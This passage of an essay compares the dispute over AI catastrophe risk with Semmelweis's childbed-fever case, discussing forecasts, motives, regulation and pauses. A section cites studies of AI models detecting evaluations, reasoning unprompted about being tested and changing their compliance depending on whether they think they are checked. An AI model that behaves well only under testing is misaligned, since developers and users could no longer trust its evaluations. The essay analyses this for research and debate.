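In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics and the worried group nearly agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, at 90 and 88 per cent. Dividing each group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, which is 0.13 per cent for the skeptics and 23 per cent for the worried group. This calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it shows that the groups disagree mainly about how dangerous powerful AI would be. If the skeptics had been certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would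 have risen only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent.

The record still matters, because the second factor depends partly on timing. The median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it and more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. A forecaster who assumed the world would change slowly, and then saw AI repeatedly beat expectations, should trust that assumption less. This applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they predict slow adoption rather than slow invention, though adoption also appears to have been fast, judging by the revenue figures.

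### Motives

It is much harder to show that skeptics reject the evidence for bad reasons. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, stock options and prestige depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe. This conflict of interest is real and is a good reason to want outside evaluators. But if it explained skepticism, the people with the most to lose should be the most dismissive, and several of them are not. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build AI.

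Kayser-Bril would answer that talk of danger also serves their interests. But if both warning of a catastrophe and denying one can be signs of greed, greed does little to explain why people disagree. Nor does someone's motive for holding a belief show that the belief is false.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about skeptics' motives. They announce that their survey will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive. They also sort skeptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume the arguments are mistaken before discussing them.

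Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, finds explanations from self-interest "too glib". He is worried about superintelligence himself, and thinks the two sides sincerely hold different assumptions. He points out that many worried people have given up fortunes to work on safety, and that skeptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. Giving up a fortune is good evidence of sincerity, but the point about staying alive is weaker, because one engineer who leaves an AI company gives up a large salary and hardly changes the risk to the world. That gives the engineer a reason to keep the job and to find comforting beliefs about it.

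The adversarial collaboration does not rule out such influences. Both groups thought that one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that social ties affect opinions on both sides. But the most skeptical people in the study were superforecasters, who do not generally earn their living by building AI, so their doubts need another explanation. A plausible one is their stated distrust of long theoretical arguments.

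AI safety researchers can face the same accusation. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, an essay by the anonymous writer funnyfranco (2025), argues that AI will inevitably cause extinction and that safety researchers avoid this conclusion because their funding and careers depend on there being a solution. Instead of Semmelweis, the essay cites neural networks and quantum mechanics as ideas that academics resisted. The writer took it as a sign of discomfort when forum readers voted down an earlier essay without comment, but readers also vote down arguments they think are bad. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts much of the case for existential risk from AI, did explain his vote. He wrote that academics developed quantum mechanics themselves and accepted it after rigorous testing, and that they need such standards because so many theories in physics turn out to be false.

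## How closely the Vienna case matches the dispute over AI risk

A physician who doubted Semmelweis could look up how many women had died in each clinic, but there has been no AI catastrophe, so there are no deaths from one to count. People can count how often today's AI systems misbehave, though, so we need to compare the Vienna case with misbehaviour and with catastrophe separately.

| Feature | Childbed fever in Vienna | Misbehaviour by today's AI | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
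|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm happened, and has anyone counted it? | Yes, 1,989 deaths in the First Clinic from 1841 to 1846 | Yes, mostly in tests | No |
| Is there a comparison group? | The Second Clinic | Other models, or the same model under different conditions | None |
| How soon does a remedy show results? | Within weeks, and convincingly within two years | Often as soon as someone repeats the test | Perhaps never |
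| What does the remedy cost? | Chlorinated lime, time and sore hands | Testing and some delay | Anything from a little to a great deal |
| Who would have to admit fault? | Doctors who had examined patients | Developers | Nobody yet |

Misbehaviour by today's models resembles the Vienna case on most of these points, and catastrophe on hardly any.

The speed of the results matters most for the argument. Anyone who attributed the fall in deaths in Vienna to chance or the season could test that explanation with a few more months of figures.

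Waiting does much less to settle an argument about catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the skeptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, 20 per cent is about 0.3 per cent a year, so both groups should have been almost sure of getting through any one year. A year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence for either side, and it would not show that a safeguard had worked. If the risk is low now and rises later, the early years are even weaker evidence.

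Early climate science is a closer match for this part of the dispute. Nielsen describes how Arrhenius and Ångström, two leading scientists of the early twentieth century, believed different simplified models and so disagreed about whether people could warm the climate. Researchers began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s, and they needed decades more observation to reach the modern consensus. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simplified models. If he is right, two well-informed people can disagree about catastrophe without either ignoring evidence. But climate scientists could improve their models while the warming was still slight, and AI researchers may not get that much time.

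The two cases also differ over fault. Semmelweis told the doctors whose habits he wanted to change that they had killed their patients. Nobody can accuse AI developers of a catastrophe that has not happened, but Nielsen believes that many people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He believes their work speeds up AI development by making AI a more attractive product. Like the doctors of the First Clinic, these researchers are trying to help. But Nielsen has no counts of harm to support the charge, and he writes that he desperately hopes he is wrong. If he is right, the people with the most painful admission to make already take the risk seriously, so guilt would do little to explain why skeptics don't.

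### Which claim skeptics dispute

People who warn about AI make at least three claims that need different evidence:

- AI models misbehave in tests.
- A particular cause explains the misbehaviour, such as training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed.
- More advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

These claims don't match Semmelweis's three exactly. His procedure claim was about a remedy, and nobody in Vienna disputed that women were dying. But as in Vienna, the broadest claim goes furthest beyond the data, and a person can reject it while accepting the others. According to Jadraque and Carter, Braun did much the same when he accepted the washing but not the claim of a single cause.

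Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, takes a similar position on AI. Gyges considers AI dangerous in the same way as physics or biology, "but perhaps more so", and supports safety evaluations, criteria for releasing models and research into how they work. Gyges rejects the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and the long or permanent ban that some people think must follow from it. Newport and Kayser-Bril also accept that AI does harm but doubt the predicted catastrophe. These few writers are not a representative sample, but most of the AI researchers Field surveyed thought concern about catastrophic risks was appropriate, even though many also thought people overstated the risks.

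Another list of misbehaving models would support a claim that Gyges already accepts, so it is a mistake to show one to someone like Gyges and treat continued doubt as denial. To bear on the dispute, the list would have to include evidence about what happens as models become more capable.

People also use "catastrophe" for harms of very different sizes. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed an AI safety bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 or more deaths, and drew a backlash for it. From 1841 to 1846, the First Clinic recorded 50 deaths about every two months. A skeptic can expect an AI accident on that scale and still think extinction very unlikely. Anyone who accuses skeptics of denying catastrophe should first say how large a catastrophe they mean.

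### A model that behaves well only in tests

Levy asked Semmelweis how a trace of matter could kill, and skeptics similarly ask how a misbehaving chatbot could lead to disaster. One failure that worries researchers is a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Its good test results would then tell developers little about how it treats real users. For this to end in catastrophe, five things would have to be true:

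1. The model can tell a test from real use.
2. It does so without anyone asking it to.
3. It behaves differently as a result.
4. It behaves worse in real use than in tests.
5. Its bad behaviour is harmful enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody stops it in time.

There is good evidence for the first step. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge whether each came from a test. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its others.

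Li and colleagues did not measure whether models think, unprompted, about being tested or whether they act on it, because methods for measuring that are still new. For the second step, they cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. This shows that models sometimes think about being tested without being prompted to.

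The evidence on the third and fourth steps is more surprising. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026) gave 35 freely available models 200 harmful requests and varied what the models were told about the situation. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the requests when told nothing about the situation, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Chance variation does not explain these differences, since repeated runs on identical harmless prompts differed by only about 0.1 percentage points on average.

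The fall to 13.2 per cent is what we would expect if models behave better when they know someone is checking. But they behaved at least as well when they read that the situation was real, the opposite of the feared failure. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful. They may also not have believed the statement, since real users seldom say that they are real. Either way, the experiment supports the third step much better than the fourth.

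Some apparent awareness of tests is also just recognition of their format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which some test questions looked like casual conversation and some ordinary requests looked like test questions. One version of Google's Gemma 2, which had scored 0.68 at telling tests from real use, scored 0.51 on these prompts, about the same as guessing, because it had been relying on the format. Semmelweis made a comparable mistake when he judged the danger by the smell of decay.

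If models react only to the format of a test, developers can solve much of the problem by making tests look like ordinary use. That will not be enough if models recognise the purpose of a test, and there is some evidence that they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that the internal activity of all six models it covers distinguishes tests from real use. When Nayan and colleagues altered the relevant internal signals in small models, behaviour changed on three tasks, while random alterations had no such effect. But ability, behaviour and internal signals were only loosely connected across models, and 1 of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly treats awareness of tests as several partly related things, and warns that a model can look safer partly because it recognises a test.

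### When it is fair to ask for a mechanism

Whether a skeptic can fairly ask for the missing steps depends on the claim. Developers can find out whether a particular model behaves worse with real users than in tests by comparing its test results with records of real use, without first explaining what happens inside the model. A developer who refused to make that comparison without such an explanation would be like a physician who refused to try chlorine until someone explained how a trace of matter could kill.

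Asking for a mechanism is much fairer when the claim is about catastrophe. Semmelweis could show that handwashing worked without knowing why, because he could compare deaths before and after it was introduced. Nobody has figures for AI systems that do not exist yet, so extending today's test results to them requires an account of why the failure happens and why it would persist in more capable models. In this example, the fourth step still lacks good evidence, and the fifth depends on abilities and safeguards that future systems may or may not have.

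Skeptics should meet the same standard and explain the mechanism they rely on. If they expect developers to notice the failure and fix it, they should say how developers would notice a failure that disappears whenever they test for it. Many of Semmelweis's critics never held the theory of epidemic influence to this standard.

The Vienna case does support accusing some people, such as Klein, of ignoring evidence. Klein could have tested his doubts against his own clinic's records. AI developers similarly hold records of real use that outsiders mostly cannot see. A company that could easily check those records for signs of a dangerous failure, and chose not to, would deserve the comparison with Klein, but it would be unfair to a writer who has read the arguments and doubts that AI will cause extinction.

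### Who the establishment is

The familiar story needs an outsider and an establishment that rejects him. In the dispute over AI it is hard to say who is which. In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports. On 30 November several of their leaders spoke up again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law built on five principles:

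- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test and audit them
- evaluators work inside the companies
- a speed limit prevents AI from building ever better AI unchecked
- government and industry control the overall pace of development

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only the large companies in an industry can afford to follow.

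Semmelweis was an assistant on a temporary contract whose professor could replace him, while Amodei runs one of the most powerful AI companies in the world. Someone who wants to cast Amodei as Semmelweis can still point to Washington, where, as Curi reports, officials wish that AI executives would stop warning people, and Senator Bernie Moreno complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Those who would rather cast him as the establishment can cite Karpf (2026), who agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Both descriptions of Amodei are accurate, but we can't tell from either whether his warnings are true.

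Sacks also argues that, whatever anyone's motives, the costs of complying are fixed and so weigh more heavily on a small company than on a large one. He thinks the plan cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei presents his proposal as legislation for frontier AI, the most advanced models. If the law applied only to those, most small companies would avoid the cost. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and alter. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the law covered those too.

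### Chlorine, safeguards and a pause

Chlorine washing was cheap enough that a physician could sensibly try it while doubting that it worked. Some AI precautions are similarly cheap, at least for a large company. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), it has also been running a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit.

The legal version would be a greater burden. VandeHei and Allen describe it as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. If a company produced a new generation every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of each cycle, though other work could continue. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Such delays are serious for a business, but the public loses little if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

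People can accept the warnings without supporting a general pause, which is a different kind of remedy. Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. As his last reason suggests, a company that pauses alone may only let its competitors overtake it. This is an important difference from Vienna, where handwashing protected a clinic's own patients whatever other clinics did.

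A pause can also cost lives. Gyges quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped start the debate about AI and extinction, on the point that everyone alive is already going to die and that superintelligence might change this. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths and that a pause delayed this by a year, at a cost of 600,000 lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by

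600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075 percentage points

Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent would need the pause to remove only about 1/2,700 of that risk, compared with about a sixteenth for someone who put it at 0.12 per cent. Even a firm skeptic could therefore support a pause that worked well. But if the pause let less careful developers take the lead and so raised the risk by 0.0075 percentage points, the expected loss of life from the pause would double.

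In this example, whether the pause would lower the risk at all matters more than the size of the risk, and nobody has figures on the pause's effect. Physicians in 1847 had no comparable reason to fear that handwashing would kill more women. They could also try it for a few months and count the deaths, but a year's pause would leave no such record of whether it had helped.

### Semmelweis as a warning to those who warn

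People who warn about AI usually identify with Semmelweis, but he is an awkward example for them because his universal claim went far beyond his evidence from one clinic. Someone who sees models cheat in tests and concludes that every superintelligence will kill everyone makes a similar leap. The test results alone cannot justify that conclusion, though there are other arguments for it.

Semmelweis could use self-infection to explain any case that seemed to contradict him. Gyges finds the same fault in the claim that doom is inevitable, which apparently no test could refute. Gyges mentions two developments that should have made believers less worried. They used to fear that an AI in somebody's basement could rapidly improve itself beyond human control, but modern systems need vast amounts of computing power and electricity. Models have also become good at understanding what people want.

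The need for computing power makes one route to catastrophe much less likely. The progress in understanding is less reassuring, because a model can identify what people want without acting on it. Gyges then infers that believers do not base their position on evidence at all. This accusation is no better supported than Yampolskiy's identical one against skeptics. For example, the worried group in the adversarial collaboration looked for findings that would change their minds.

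Gyges has a better reply to the common argument for doom that developers will probably build a dangerous AI system because most possible systems would be dangerous. Most possible proteins do not work, yet living things are full of proteins that do, because evolution does not select them at random. Training does not select AI systems at random either, which defeats the argument from numbers alone but leaves open which systems it does select. If developers reward good test results, they might get models that behave well only in tests.

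Semmelweis also treated his opponents' ideas carelessly. According to Carter, he dismissed Braun's suggestion that microscopic parasites might cause the disease without considering it. Braun was wrong about how the parasites travelled, but he had proposed a living cause, which Semmelweis's own theory lacked. People who warn about AI could miss good ideas in the same way if they treat every skeptic as a denier.

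Semmelweis's allies did not all share his theory. Historians usually count Skoda and Rokitansky among his supporters, but Carter relates that in 1864, when they advised on a new maternity hospital in Prague, they blamed epidemics of childbed fever on miasma and did not mention Semmelweis. The people who warn about AI also disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. So a good argument against inevitable doom does not count against Amodei's safeguards.

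### Alarms that came to nothing

Skeptics of AI risk also argue from history. Nielsen observes that many people dismiss the danger of superintelligence because they remember earlier panics, such as those over the population bomb and the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000. They reason that people were afraid before and nothing happened, so nothing will happen this time.

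Citing one false alarm has the same flaw as the argument from Semmelweis. It shows only that alarms can be false. Even if 90 of every 100 past alarms had been right, someone looking for a false one would have ten to choose from. To learn anything about AI from past alarms, we would need to know how often alarms with similar evidence behind them turned out to be true. We cannot work that out from a list of famous false alarms, and it is just as easy to list dangers that people took too lightly, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

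Nielsen uses a similar example. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and added that he spoke as an expert in explosives. His mistake is a good reason not to trust an expert's confidence blindly, but neither it nor the Y2K bug is evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

The Y2K bug is a poor example of a false alarm, because programmers spent years repairing the software before the date arrived. When people act on a warning and the harm does not come, the warning can look foolish. If Klein had introduced chlorine washing along with routine dissection in 1823, deaths in the hospital might never have risen, and his students might have wondered why they had to wash with something that hurt their hands.
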